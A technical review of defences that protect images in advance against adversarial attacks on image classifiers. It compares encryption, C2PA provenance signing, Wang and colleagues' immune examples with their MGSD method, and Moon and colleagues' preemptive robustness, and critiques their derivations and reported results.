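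The usual protection against interception is encryption, which Moon and colleagues do not discuss. Browsers and apps normally send uploads over HTTPS, which encrypts the data so that someone on the same wireless network cannot see the photograph, and adds a check so that the server rejects data changed on the way. This stops the basic form of the attack whatever the image or the size of the perturbation, without altering the photograph.

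HTTPS protects the photograph only between the two ends of the connection. Malicious software on the phone can alter the photograph before the app encrypts it, a company proxy that decrypts traffic for inspection can alter it on the way, and an intruder on the server can alter it afterwards. A pre-defence could still help in these cases if the user's software protects the photograph before the attacker reaches it. Wang, Chang and colleagues exclude attacks on the camera or the software before export, because an attacker with full control at that stage defeats any defence on the user's side.

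Signed provenance covers more of the image's history. The *Content Credentials* specification, a standard published by the industry coalition C2PA, describes a manifest that software attaches to a file and signs cryptographically. The manifest records where the file came from and what was done to it. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone alters the picture later, the hash no longer matches, and anyone who checks the signature can see that.

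An attacker can avoid this check by deleting the manifest. C2PA's security notes state that the standard does not protect against complete removal. The photograph then looks like any other unsigned photograph online, and a platform can't treat all of those as suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company's tool for identifying images made with its products also gives no definite result when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark, because someone may have stripped them.

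One possible remedy in the C2PA notes is a soft binding, such as an invisible watermark, which stays in the picture and lets a checker look up the missing manifest in an online store. The checker could then see that the file differs from the signed original. But ordinary resizing or compression also changes the hash, so a mismatch alone does not show that the image was attacked.

Platforms often remove or ignore provenance data. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance marker to eight large social platforms, and all eight stripped the marker. Only YouTube added any warning, in a description that viewers had to open. Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram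 labelled only 15 of 105 images. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a commentary by IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, adds that Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's.

These tests covered the labelling of AI-generated content, and none involved an altered photograph. They are still relevant because if a platform strips the signature from an upload, later viewers have no signature to check.

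A user can combine signing with a pre-defence, and it is simpler to protect the photograph before signing it. If a camera signs the photograph first, the protective change breaks the match with the hash, unless the editing software records the change and signs the result. The table compares the three measures, assuming that the protection works against the attack in question.

| What the attacker does | Encryption in transit | Signed provenance | Pre-defence |
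|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an upload on the network | Prevents it | Reveals it, if the service checks | Helps |
| Alters the stored file on a server | No effect | Reveals it, if someone checks | Helps |
| Downloads a published image, alters it and uploads it again | No effect | Reveals it only if the attacker leaves the manifest in place or a checker can recover it | Helps, if the published image was protected |
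| Starts from an older, unprotected copy | No effect | Same as above, if the copy was signed | No effect |
| Starts from their own photograph | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Puts a misleading sticker on a real road sign | No effect | No effect | Comes too late, because the camera records the sticker |

A pre-defence adds the most protection when images are altered after publication, because encryption does not prevent this and the attacker can remove a signature. This is also when an attacker is most likely to find an older copy.

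### Who gains

A pre-defence helps the owner of an image when a wrong prediction about that image would harm them. For example, a seller wants a search engine to classify a product picture correctly, and a user doesn't want an offensive tag on a family photograph. An attacker who wants a particular offensive tag needs a targeted attack, which is harder than causing just any mistake. Moon and colleagues tested with untargeted attacks, but if every image within the attacker's perturbation budget keeps the right class, a targeted attack fails too.

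The owner may also lose the use of privacy tools, which depend on making a model fail. RGAN, one of the five generators in Wang and colleagues' tests, is such a tool, and it can later remove its own perturbation almost without loss. Once an image has been made immune to RGAN, its owner can no longer use RGAN to hide it.

A platform gets more accurate predictions on honest users' photographs. Under Wang, Chang and colleagues' approach, it does not have to retrain its models or even know that users are protecting their images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that protecting images in advance reverses the usual meaning of black-box. A model is hardest to defend when the attacker has full access to it, whereas an image is harder to protect without access to the model, and owners can rarely inspect the service that will process their images.

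User-side pre-defence does not protect a platform against users who are themselves the attackers. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a moderation filter chooses the picture and has no reason to protect it first. The same is true of someone who perturbs a photograph of their own face to avoid recognition. Both hold the original image, so they can attack it without the defence ever being applied.

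For the operator of a weak model, who is central to Wang and colleagues' argument, the benefit is in dispute.

### The dispute over non-robust models

Wang and colleagues present immune examples as a way to protect both images and networks, and describe non-robust networks as the ones under threat. Wang, Chang and colleagues consider non-robust models out of scope. They tested three models on CIFAR-10, using PGD at 8/255 and an attacker who knew the target model but not the defence. The table gives accuracy under attack.

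| Target model | Training | Unprotected images | Protected using a robust surrogate | Protected using the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | Adversarial | 60.2% | 78.7% | Not reported |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-56 | Ordinary | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% |

The adversarially trained model gained 18.5 points, while the two ordinary models each gained less than two. Moon and colleagues' method did no better on the ordinary models, with 0.0% and 2.8%. Computing the protection on the target itself hardly helped, so a poor match between surrogate and target cannot be the main reason for these weak results. Wang, Chang and colleagues suggest that a non-robust model has so many successful perturbations within the budget that a single protective pattern can cancel only a few of them. The protection slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 94.8% to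 95.7% for WideResNet-28-10.

Wang and colleagues' results look very different. They stopped individual generators completely on a CIFAR-10 classifier with no reported robust training. The limit on the defender's changes does not explain the difference, because one generator, AdvGAN++, was stopped by changes of 8/255, the same limit that Wang, Chang and colleagues used.

The choice of attack is a more likely explanation. All five of Wang and colleagues' attacks were trained generators. A generator's weights are fixed after training, so a defender with a copy can calculate what it will do to any image and search for one on which it fails. PGD adapts to the protected image, so it can find whatever weakness the protection has left. An attacker who knows the classifier can switch to PGD when a generator fails, so Wang and colleagues' results give little support to the claim that non-robust models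 are safe.

Their argument also concerns models run by other people who have not adopted a defence. But they justify giving the defender full knowledge of the classifier by arguing that the defender and the model's publisher face the same attackers. A publisher who cooperates this closely could also install a post-hoc defence. Their experiments use one classifier per dataset, so they do not test whether images protected for one network are safe for another.

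Wang, Chang and colleagues do find that pre-defences can help non-robust models when combined with a purifier. With a diffusion purifier in front of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under attack was 87.5% on unprotected images and 93.3% on protected ones. A stronger attack through the purifier would probably lower both figures. To get this benefit, the operator has to install a post-hoc defence, which Wang and colleagues assume many operators will not do.

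## Immune examples: protecting an image against a known attack algorithm

Wang and colleagues search for images that meet their definition of an immune example. The defender has copies of the classifier f and the attack g, and looks for an image close to the original that f classifies correctly both before and after g alters it.

### Minimising two losses at once

A predicted class is either right or wrong, so the definition itself gives the defender no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each of its two conditions with a cross-entropy loss and minimise a weighted sum:

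min over x_p within δ of x_o of [ λ · L(x_p, y) + L(g(x_p), y) ]

The first loss is low when the classifier assigns the correct class y to the protected image, and the second is low when it assigns y to the attacked version of that image. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their experiments, so the second loss counts ten times as much as the first.

Suppose g is a very simple attack that adds the same pattern r to every image. The defender can release x_o − r, and the attack then returns x_o, which the classifier labels correctly. The classifier must also label x_o − r correctly, which is why the objective includes the first loss. Subtracting the pattern in advance is not enough against most attacks, because they compute a new pattern for each image, and changing the image changes the pattern.

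The defender instead uses gradients to search for a solution. With the weights of both networks fixed, the defender passes the protected image through the attack network and then the classifier, and uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Computing this gradient is easy for AdvGAN, which uses a feed-forward network rather than an optimisation procedure, as *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains. Wang and colleagues say they chose generation-based attacks because these are strong and fast. PGD would be much harder to use as g, because the defender would have to differentiate through every step, and the sign function in each step has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

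### Signed steps and Adam

Wang and colleagues give two ways to carry out the search. The first, Gradient Sign Descent (GSD), is PGD with a minus sign:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) − α · sign(∇[ λ · L(x^(t), y) + L(g(x^(t)), y) ]) )

The CIFAR-10 experiments use five steps with α = 24 and a limit δ = 32, both out of 255. This search is coarse because the first step moves almost every colour value by 24, and the second moves it back to its starting value or out to the limit.

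The second method adds a penalty on the size of the change and uses Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to set a separate step length for each colour value. The quantity to minimise becomes

λ · L(x_p, y) + L(g(x_p), y) + η · ‖x_p − x_o‖

with η = 100 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Adam takes 500 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on MNIST, so it needs at least a hundred times as many gradient computations as GSD. In return, it finds much smaller changes. The largest change to any colour value on CIFAR-10 was 8 or 11 steps, depending on the attack, compared with 32 for GSD.

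### The immune rate

Wang and colleagues measure protection by the immune rate, the share of images on which the attack fails once they are protected. An image counts only if the classifier labels the original correctly, the attack on the original succeeds, and the classifier still labels the protected version correctly when there is no attack.

Suppose the attack fools the classifier on 90 images. After protection, the classifier labels 88 of them correctly without an attack, and the attack fools it on 18 of those 88. The attack fails on the other 70, so the immune rate is 70/88, or about 80%.

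The two dropped images are failures of the defence, because the protection caused the errors. Counting them would lower the figure only slightly, to 70/90, or 78%. The omission matters more when protection damages many images. When Wang and colleagues used GSD against AdvGAN++ on CIFAR-10, protection lowered the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images from 92.4% to 81.9%. The immune rate of 85.8% leaves out the damaged images, so a reader also needs the accuracy on protected images.

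The immune rate also leaves out images that resisted the attack until protection made them vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' second measure, the percentage-point drop in the attack success rate, includes these images.

### Results against the known attack

The CIFAR-10 classifier resembled Inception-v3, a well-known image network, and the MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained five attack generators against each:

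- ATN, which transforms each image so that the classifier assigns it to class 0
- UAN, the Universal Adversarial Network, which makes one pattern for all images
- AdvGAN
- AdvGAN++
- RGAN, the privacy tool that can remove its own perturbation

On unprotected MNIST images, the attacks' success rates ranged from 78.1% for UAN to 99.5% for RGAN. Wang and colleagues then protected images against either AdvGAN or AdvGAN++ and ran all five attacks on them. The next table covers only the attack the defender prepared for. "Accuracy" means accuracy on protected images before any attack.

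| Images | Known attack | GSD: accuracy | GSD: immune rate | Adam: accuracy | Adam: immune rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 90.0% | 79.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN++ | 81.9% | 85.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.4% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | AdvGAN++ | 86.5% | 89.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Adam did better in every row. With Adam, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 reaches 100%, higher than on the original photographs, because the search uses the correct class y and so also corrects images that the classifier had misclassified. An image's owner can supply y by hand, but software that took y from the classifier's prediction would reinforce the classifier's mistakes.

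Images protected with Adam did badly against the other four attacks. Their immune rate averaged about 11% across both datasets, both known attacks and the four remaining attacks in each case, with a range of 0.0% to 41.1%. The average for GSD was 36.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gradient-based protection transfers better between attacks. Part of this advantage probably comes from larger changes, since GSD altered colour values about three to four times as much on CIFAR-10 and at least twice as much on MNIST. In their own tests with different limits, larger changes raised the immune rate. Measuring how much the search method itself contributes would require a comparison with changes of equal size.

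Overfitting is still a plausible part of the explanation. Adam can take hundreds of small steps towards an image that suits one generator exactly, while the size penalty removes any part of the perturbation not needed for that. Wang, Chang and colleagues describe a similar effect between models, where directly lowering the loss on one surrogate makes the protection fit that surrogate too closely.

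One entry in these results is impossible. For CIFAR-10 images protected against AdvGAN using Adam, Wang and colleagues give the drop in AdvGAN++'s success rate as −2.6 points, which means a rise of 2.6 points. AdvGAN++ had already succeeded on 98.6% of unprotected images, so its new success rate would be 101.2%. The immune rate in the same cell, 0.7%, is possible and also indicates that the protection did almost nothing against AdvGAN++.

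Some other entries are also inconsistent. In the best result for ATN on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 78.9% of unprotected images, and the immune rate was 40.5%. The attack therefore still worked on 59.5% of the images where it had succeeded before, or about 47% of all images. But the reported drop of 49.7 points would leave a success rate of only 29.2%. Some of the CIFAR-10 figures for UAN have the same problem. The two measures may count success differently, although their definitions don't suggest this. Both measures show the same overall pattern, but small differences between entries deserve little weight.

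### The mask in MGSD

To improve transfer between attacks, Wang and colleagues modify the signed-step method. They call the result Masked Gradient Sign Descent (MGSD).

The gradient predicts the effect of a step accurately only when the step is small, but GSD moves thousands of colour values by 24 at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that the search would be more stable if each colour value in the protected image moved in the same direction as the corresponding value in the attack's output. They try to ensure this by ignoring part of the gradient.

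The mask compares two gradients of the attack loss L(g(x_p), y). Let u be the gradient with respect to the protected image, and h the gradient with respect to the attack's output. For colour value k,

M_k = 1 if u_k and h_k have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The update then uses

sign( λ · ∇L(x_p, y) + M ⊙ u )

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that u counts only where the mask is 1.

The justification depends on a formula for how much each value of the attack's output changes after a signed step. In the notation used here, with n colour values, Wang and colleagues state that output value k changes by approximately

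Δ_k = −α · ( |u_1| + … + |u_n| ) / h_k

If this were correct, output value k would always move in the direction opposite to h_k. The corresponding value in the protected image moves opposite to u_k, so the two values would move in the same direction exactly when u_k and h_k have the same sign, which is the condition in the mask.

### An error in the derivation

The formula is wrong whenever more than one output value contributes to the gradient. The chain rule gives each entry of u as a sum over all the output values:

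u_i = h_1 · ∂g_1/∂x_i + … + h_n · ∂g_n/∂x_i

The appendix keeps only the term of this sum for output value k and treats it as the whole of u. It repeats this for each k. A second proof in the appendix starts from Taylor's formula but uses the same step.

The formula makes the total change in the loss n times too large, where n is the number of output values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 784 for an MNIST digit). To first order, the total change is the sum of h_k · Δ_k over all output values, and for a signed step it must equal −α · (|u_1| + … + |u_n|). The formula sets each single product h_k · Δ_k equal to that total.

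An example with two colour values shows that the direction can be wrong too. Suppose the attack returns

a_1 = x_1 and a_2 = x_2 − 3x_1

and the loss rises by one unit for each unit that a_1 or a_2 rises, so h = (1, 1). Raising x_1 by one raises a_1 by one and lowers a_2 by three, so u = (−2, 1). A signed step therefore raises x_1 by α and lowers x_2 by α.

| | Change in a_1 | Change in a_2 | Change in the loss |
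|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | +α | −4α | −3α |
| According to the formula | −3α | −3α | −6α |

The formula doubles the change in the loss, as expected with two values, and it also gets the direction of a_1 wrong. The mask would remove x_1 from the attack part of the update because u_1 and h_1 have opposite signs. But x_1 and a_1 both rose, so even without the mask they moved together, which is the condition Wang and colleagues wanted to enforce.

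### What the mask may do instead

The mask can still make sense as a heuristic, for a different reason. It gives up some protection against the known attack in exchange for protection that depends less on that attack's peculiarities. In the example, raising x_1 lowers the loss only because this attack subtracts 3x_1 from the second value. A second attack might just add a fixed pattern, so that a_1 and a_2 rise and fall with x_1 and x_2. If the loss responds to its output in the same way, the unmasked step changes the loss by α − α = 0, while the masked step, which moves only x_2, lowers it by α. Against the first attack, the masked step also lowers the loss by α, compared with 3α for the unmasked step.

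AdvGAN's design fits this explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how its generator outputs a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the original image. Each colour value therefore affects the output both directly and through the generator's response. The direct effect contributes h_k to u_k, so h_k and u_k can differ in sign only where the generator's response contributes a larger amount with the opposite sign. That response depends on the weights of one trained generator. If an attack adds the same pattern to every image, the two gradients are equal, so the mask removes nothing.

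The explanation is weaker for AdvGAN++. According to *AdvGAN++* (2019), earlier generators failed to exploit the target model's latent features, the internal values the network computes before it makes a prediction. AdvGAN++ was designed to use them. Using them makes the link between an input value and the same position in the output less direct, so comparing signs position by position gives the defender less information.

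In the full MGSD update, the mask hardly shortens the step, which undercuts the appendix's argument that the mask reduces the approximation error. A signed step is shorter when fewer values move, but the appendix's calculation covers only the attack loss. MGSD adds λ · ∇L(x_p, y) before taking the sign, and the sign function discards the size of each entry. Where the mask is 0, the colour value therefore still moves by the full α unless this added gradient is exactly zero, even though its weight λ is only 0.1. It moves in the direction that makes the classifier more confident about the unattacked image.

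This probably explains why MGSD also raised accuracy on unattacked images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images protected against AdvGAN++ rose from 81.9% to 95.4%, and on the corresponding MNIST images from 86.5% to 99.8%. Greater confidence in the correct class may also help against unfamiliar attacks. Wang and colleagues do not report a test with a random mask that removes the same number of values, which would show whether comparing the signs matters.

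### Transfer to other attacks

Wang and colleagues also combined MGSD with two techniques that attackers use to make adversarial examples transfer. Polyak momentum carries part of each step into the next. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using gradients sampled around the previous image, so the search depends less on irregularities at a single point. The table gives the mean immune rate against attacks the defender had not prepared for, over the same 16 combinations.

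| Method | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Signed steps alone | 36.5% | 48.3% |
| With Polyak momentum | 53.9% | 62.9% |
| With variance tuning | 59.9% | 67.8% |

The mask raised the immune rate in all 48 comparisons behind this table, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Most of the improvement came from the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the mask added 21 points with signed steps alone, compared with only three on CIFAR-10. Variance tuning on its own added 23 points across both datasets, about twice as much as the mask on its own. In one case, AdvGAN on MNIST, the mask lowered the immune rate against the known attack from 96.4% to 93.4%. A loss of this kind is to be expected from the two-value example.

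The mean of 67.8% for the best method hides large differences between attacks.

| Images | Protected against | ATN | UAN | AdvGAN | AdvGAN++ | RGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 78.5% | 93.7% | 99.5% (known) | 36.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN++ | 79.3% | 96.6% | 48.4% | 100.0% (known) | 59.4% |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 40.5% | 63.2% | 100.0% (known) | 67.3% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | AdvGAN++ | 36.9% | 30.3% | 74.5% | 99.7% (known) | 84.9% |

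Protection against one attack does not necessarily transfer better to related attacks than to others. On CIFAR-10, protection against AdvGAN worked almost perfectly against RGAN but poorly against AdvGAN++, which is based on AdvGAN.

An average over attacks also overstates the protection, because attackers can choose which attack to use. Someone who finds that AdvGAN fails on a CIFAR-10 photograph can try AdvGAN++, which still worked on 64% of the images it had worked on before they were protected. With the most effective attack in each row of the table, the immune rate is only between 30.3% and 48.4%. The defender could add a loss term for each of several attacks, but Wang and colleagues protected each image against only one.

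Wang and colleagues tried different values for the number of steps, the step size and the limit on the change, and looked at the immune rates against the four unfamiliar attacks before fixing the settings for their experiments. The reported transfer may therefore be somewhat higher than it would be against an attack that wasn't used in the tuning.

They found that larger steps transferred better, and suggest that small steps overfit the known attack. At the lowest settings, smaller total changes to the images may also have reduced transfer, since five steps of 4 can change a colour value by at most 20, well below the CIFAR-10 limit of 32.

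### What the experiments leave open

The transfer rates cover only changes of attack, not of classifier, because every generator was trained to fool the classifier that the defender used to compute the protection.

The attack networks were also trained only on ordinary images and stayed fixed afterwards. An attacker who knew about the defence could run it on a large set of images and train a new generator on the results. The defender could then compute protections against the new generator, but could not change the images already released. Wang and colleagues do not test this exchange, but they acknowledge that attackers might detect and disrupt the protective changes, and leave the problem for future work.

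Wang and colleagues did not test PGD or AutoAttack either, and immune rates against generators cannot be used to estimate how well the same images would resist attacks that adapt to each image.

The CIFAR-10 images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the MNIST images were 28 by 28. Wang and colleagues used them because the published generators had been developed on images of that size. A larger photograph gives both the attacker and the defender many more values to change, and it is unclear from the experiments which would benefit more.

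### Follow-up work

Some of the same researchers later extended the method to larger images and more attacks in *Immune Defense Based on Hyperbolic Tangent and Moments* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They added two datasets, STL-10 and Caltech-256. Images in Caltech-256 measure around 370 by 320 pixels and belong to 257 categories. They tested four classifiers, including the widely used ResNet-50.

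The paper again offers one method for a known attack, Hyperbolic Tangent Immune Defense (HTID), and another for unknown attacks, Moment-based Immune Defense (MID). HTID's name suggests that it borrows a technique from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which writes each colour value as a hyperbolic tangent to keep the search within the valid range. MID replaces MGSD and uses a mean and a variance to improve transfer.

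Wu and colleagues protected images against AdvGAN and tested them against 11 other attacks. The table gives the mean immune rates.

| Images | HTID | MID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 62.1% |
| MNIST | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| STL-10 | 39.3% | 56.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 33.0% | 48.7% |

The idea therefore still has an effect on larger photographs, but on Caltech-256 the other attacks still worked on about half of the images they had worked on before. MID's figure of 62.1% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 76% average that variance-tuned MGSD reached when it protected against AdvGAN. Because the earlier average covers only four other attacks, the gap suggests that this first set made transfer look more effective than it is, and it does not show that MID is the weaker method.

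Researchers outside this group have made little use of immune examples. Wang, Chang and colleagues compare their preemptive defence with six earlier ones, including those of Moon and colleagues and of Frosio and Kautz, but not with *Immune Defense*. *Immune Defense* does not use the standard attacks from research on those other preemptive defences, so the two sets of results have no test in common.

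The group now describes the method more cautiously. The 2023 paper described MID as preventing someone from turning an image into an adversarial example. *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include all four from the 2024 paper, describes it as reducing that possibility. The review also mentions MID among generation-based attacks, while its chapter on defence covers only adversarial training, detection and denoising.

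## Moving an image to a nearby point where attacks fail

Protecting an image against one attack generator often leaves it vulnerable to another. In Moon and colleagues' method, the defender attacks the image again at each step of the search, then moves it away from the worst attack found. The aim is to reach the robust region, where no attack within the budget works. The closest earlier method is the unadversarial example.

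### Patterns that help a classifier

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, turned the usual attack around and looked for a change r that lowers the loss:

min over r of L(x + r, y)

The paper assumes that the designer controls only the object in front of the camera, because a designer who controlled every pixel could simply write the correct label into the image. A drone operator, for example, can repaint a landing pad but can't choose the weather.

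To make a printed patch for one class, the designer pastes the patch onto a training photograph of that class at a random position, size and angle, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's colour values, and takes a signed step that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many photographs produces a patch that helps the classifier wherever it appears. For a three-dimensional object, the designer adjusts the surface texture in the same way, using computer-rendered views against random backgrounds.

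A patch covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph raised classification accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, that the designers had not used in making the patches. They also taped printed patches to four household objects and photographed the objects from many angles. The classifier recognised a toy racing car in 83% of the photographs with a patch and 22% without. For an eggnog carton, the figures were 44% and 22%.

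These patches are plainly visible, and the designer has to know what the object is. They also don't guarantee protection against an attacker, because an image can be close to a decision boundary even when the classifier recognises it with high confidence.

Suppose again that an image is a single number. Class A occupies the numbers from 0 to 10, and the classifier is most confident at 2. The original is 3, and the attacker and the defender can each move an image by up to 4. A defender who only lowers the loss of the image itself will move it to 2, and the attacker can then push it to −2, outside the class. Only the numbers from 4 to 6 are safe. To find them, the defender has to consider the loss at the worst point the attacker can reach.

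### The inner attack and the outer step

Moon and colleagues look for the image x_p within δ of the original image x_o that minimises the worst-case loss, which is the maximum of L(x_a, ŷ) over all x_a within ε of x_p. Here ŷ = f(x_o) is the classifier's prediction for the original image. They use this prediction instead of a true label because people rarely label the photographs they upload, even though doing so reinforces any mistake the classifier makes.

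Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it with PGD. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Set x_p to the original image, or to a random point within δ of it.
2. Add random noise to x_p, within ε, and run 20 steps of PGD from there. Each step raises the loss for ŷ and stays within ε of x_p. The result is an attacked image x_a.
3. Repeat step 2 with different noise until there are N attacked images.
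4. Compute the gradient of each attacked image's loss with respect to x_p, and average the N gradients.
5. Move x_p against the average gradient. If it is now more than δ from x_o, project it back to the limit.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after 100 rounds.

The number line shows why the random starts matter. With the image still at 3, the attacker can reach any number from −1 to 7. The loss is lowest at 2, so a PGD run that starts above 2 moves right and ends at 7, which is still in class A. Only a run that starts below 2 finds the successful attack at −1. Averaging over several runs makes it more likely that at least one finds a successful attack. That run also tends to affect the average more, because the cross-entropy loss is usually steeper where the classifier is wrong.

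In their experiments, however, Moon and colleagues set N to 1. They drew new noise in each of the 100 rounds, so the starts still varied, but they don't report whether more starts per round would help. Even with N = 1, each round takes 20 gradient computations for the attack and one for the outer step, or 2,100 in total for one image.

For L-infinity budgets, they also replaced the projection in step 5. They wrote each colour value as a hyperbolic tangent of an unrestricted variable, scaled so that the value can never move by more than δ. They updated these variables with RMSProp, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. They kept the projection for L2 budgets.

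### One loss term in place of two

With ŷ standing in for the correct class, the two conditions in Moon and colleagues' definition of preemptive robustness translate directly into two loss terms:

J(x_p) = L(x_p, ŷ) + max over x_a within ε of x_p of L(x_a, f(x_p))

The second term is awkward to minimise because it contains f(x_p), the predicted class of the protected image, which changes abruptly if the image crosses a boundary during the search. The method instead minimises only the worst loss for the original prediction:

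W(x_p) = max over x_a within ε of x_p of L(x_a, ŷ)

Their Lemma 1 justifies this. If W(x_p) is at most −log 0.5, or about 0.693, then J(x_p) is at most 2W(x_p), so making W small also makes J small.

The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so x_p is one of the images over which W takes the maximum. The loss of x_p for class ŷ is therefore at most W(x_p), which is at most −log 0.5. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the classifier gives ŷ a probability of at least one half. Apart from an exact tie, this makes ŷ the predicted class of x_p. The label f(x_p) in the second term of J is then ŷ, so that term equals W(x_p). The first term is at most W(x_p), so the sum is at most twice W(x_p).

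The lemma is useful only if the search brings the loss below the threshold. Moon and colleagues measured the final loss on the CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier had classified correctly, and it was below the threshold for 99.3% of them.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss, so these images are not all guaranteed to be in the robust region. They would be if the measured loss were the true maximum, because every image within reach would then have a probability of at least one half for ŷ. In all four of Moon and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, AutoAttack changed the prediction on at least 3.5% of the images that the classifier labelled correctly after protection, although only 0.7% had failed to meet the threshold. PGD must therefore have missed a stronger attack on some of the images that met it.

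### Computing a gradient through the attack

In step 4, the defender needs to know how the loss at x_a changes when x_p moves. This looks difficult because x_a is computed from x_p through 20 steps of PGD. Each step uses a gradient of the loss, so differentiating through it involves second derivatives of the loss.

Under the L-infinity norm, each PGD step adds α · sign(∇L), and a very small move of the image almost never changes any of the signs. The attack then adds the same pattern as before, so x_a moves by exactly as much as x_p. The limits on the attack also move with x_p. The gradient with respect to x_p is therefore the classifier's ordinary gradient at x_a. The sign function's zero derivative makes this calculation easier, although it had seemed like an obstacle to making immune examples against PGD.

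This shortcut doesn't account for the attacker choosing a different pattern after the image moves. If x_a is the worst image within reach, this omission matters little, because after a tiny move, switching to the best new pattern changes the loss by much less than the move itself does.

Under the L2 norm, each step adds α · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. The direction of g changes smoothly as the image moves, so the second derivatives remain. Moon and colleagues show that one step multiplies small changes to the image by the matrix

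I + α · (I − u·uᵀ) · H / ‖g‖, with u = g/‖g‖

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The factor in brackets removes the part of a change that lies along the gradient.

The update gradient can become very large because each step divides by ‖g‖, and the gradient g shrinks towards zero as the search succeeds and the classifier becomes more confident. Each step can lengthen the update gradient by a factor of up to 1 + ασ/‖g‖, where σ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, and these factors multiply over the whole attack. For the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, α was 0.125, so if σ were eight times ‖g‖, the factor could reach 2 for each step and just over a million for 20 steps.

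This is only an upper limit. The cross-entropy loss also becomes less curved as the classifier grows more confident, so H can shrink along with the gradient and the ratio need not grow. Direct evidence of instability comes from a test on a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 budget of 0.5, where the exact calculation gave erratic update gradients and did not make the image robust. Leaving out the second derivatives did make it robust. Moon and colleagues therefore drop H, which also saves a lot of memory. The matrix above then becomes the identity, and the defender again uses the classifier's gradient at the attacked image.

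### Training a classifier for images that will be moved

Developers can also prepare a classifier for protected images during training. In ordinary adversarial training, the classifier has to correctly classify every image within ε of each training image, which can be impossible when images of different classes are close together.

Suppose two training images of different classes are at 3 and −3, and an attacker can move each by up to 4. The first can end up anywhere from −1 to 7 and the second anywhere from −7 to 1. These ranges overlap, so no classifier can be right about both images under attack. Now suppose the developer expects the owners to move the images to 7 and −7 before any attack. The attacker can then reach only 3 to 11 from the first and −11 to −3 from the second, so a boundary at 0 separates the two ranges.

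Moon and colleagues call their version preemptively robust training. In principle, the developer would protect every training image with the full two-level search, attack the protected image and train the network on the result. That would take too long, so they replace the search with a single signed step that lowers the loss of the image itself for its correct class. They then run PGD from the moved image, with ten steps for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. This adds one gradient computation per training image.

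The single step is the unadversarial method applied to a whole image, and it doesn't account for the attacker. In the number-line example, it could move an image the wrong way. It probably works better here because the training makes the loss smoother around the moved images, so a step that lowers the loss at one point also tends to lower it nearby.

Since the original images can stay near the boundary, the classifier loses less accuracy. Accuracy on protected images that were not attacked was higher than with ordinary adversarial training in every test. On ImageNet, it rose from 56.24% to 61.01% for the L-infinity budget and from 55.05% to 61.60% for L2. The gains on CIFAR-10 were a little under two percentage points.

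The CIFAR-10 comparison is not quite even. For ordinary adversarial training, Moon and colleagues kept the version of the network that did best on the test set, but for their own training they kept the last version. Adversarially trained networks often gain clean accuracy late in training while losing robustness, so part of the difference may come from which version was kept.

They also do not report how well the specially trained classifiers resist attacks on unprotected images. A service would need to know this, because it would receive photographs from many people who don't use the defence. A classifier that depends on owners moving their images away from the boundary could be weaker on images that have not been moved.

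### Results against an attacker who does not know about the defence

In the main experiments, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but assumes the protected image is an original. When the protection and the attack have equal perturbation budgets, an attacked CIFAR-10 image can be up to 16/255 from the true original in L-infinity distance.

Moon and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 images from ImageNet. On ImageNet, the L2 budget of 3.0 is enough to change every colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

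| Images | Budget | Adversarial training, unprotected | Adversarial training, protected | Preemptively robust training, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 51.68% | 81.70% | 82.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 71.21% | 83.56% | 89.32% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 27.52% | 47.14% | 48.24% |
| ImageNet | L2, 3.0 | 27.58% | 43.32% | 43.60% |

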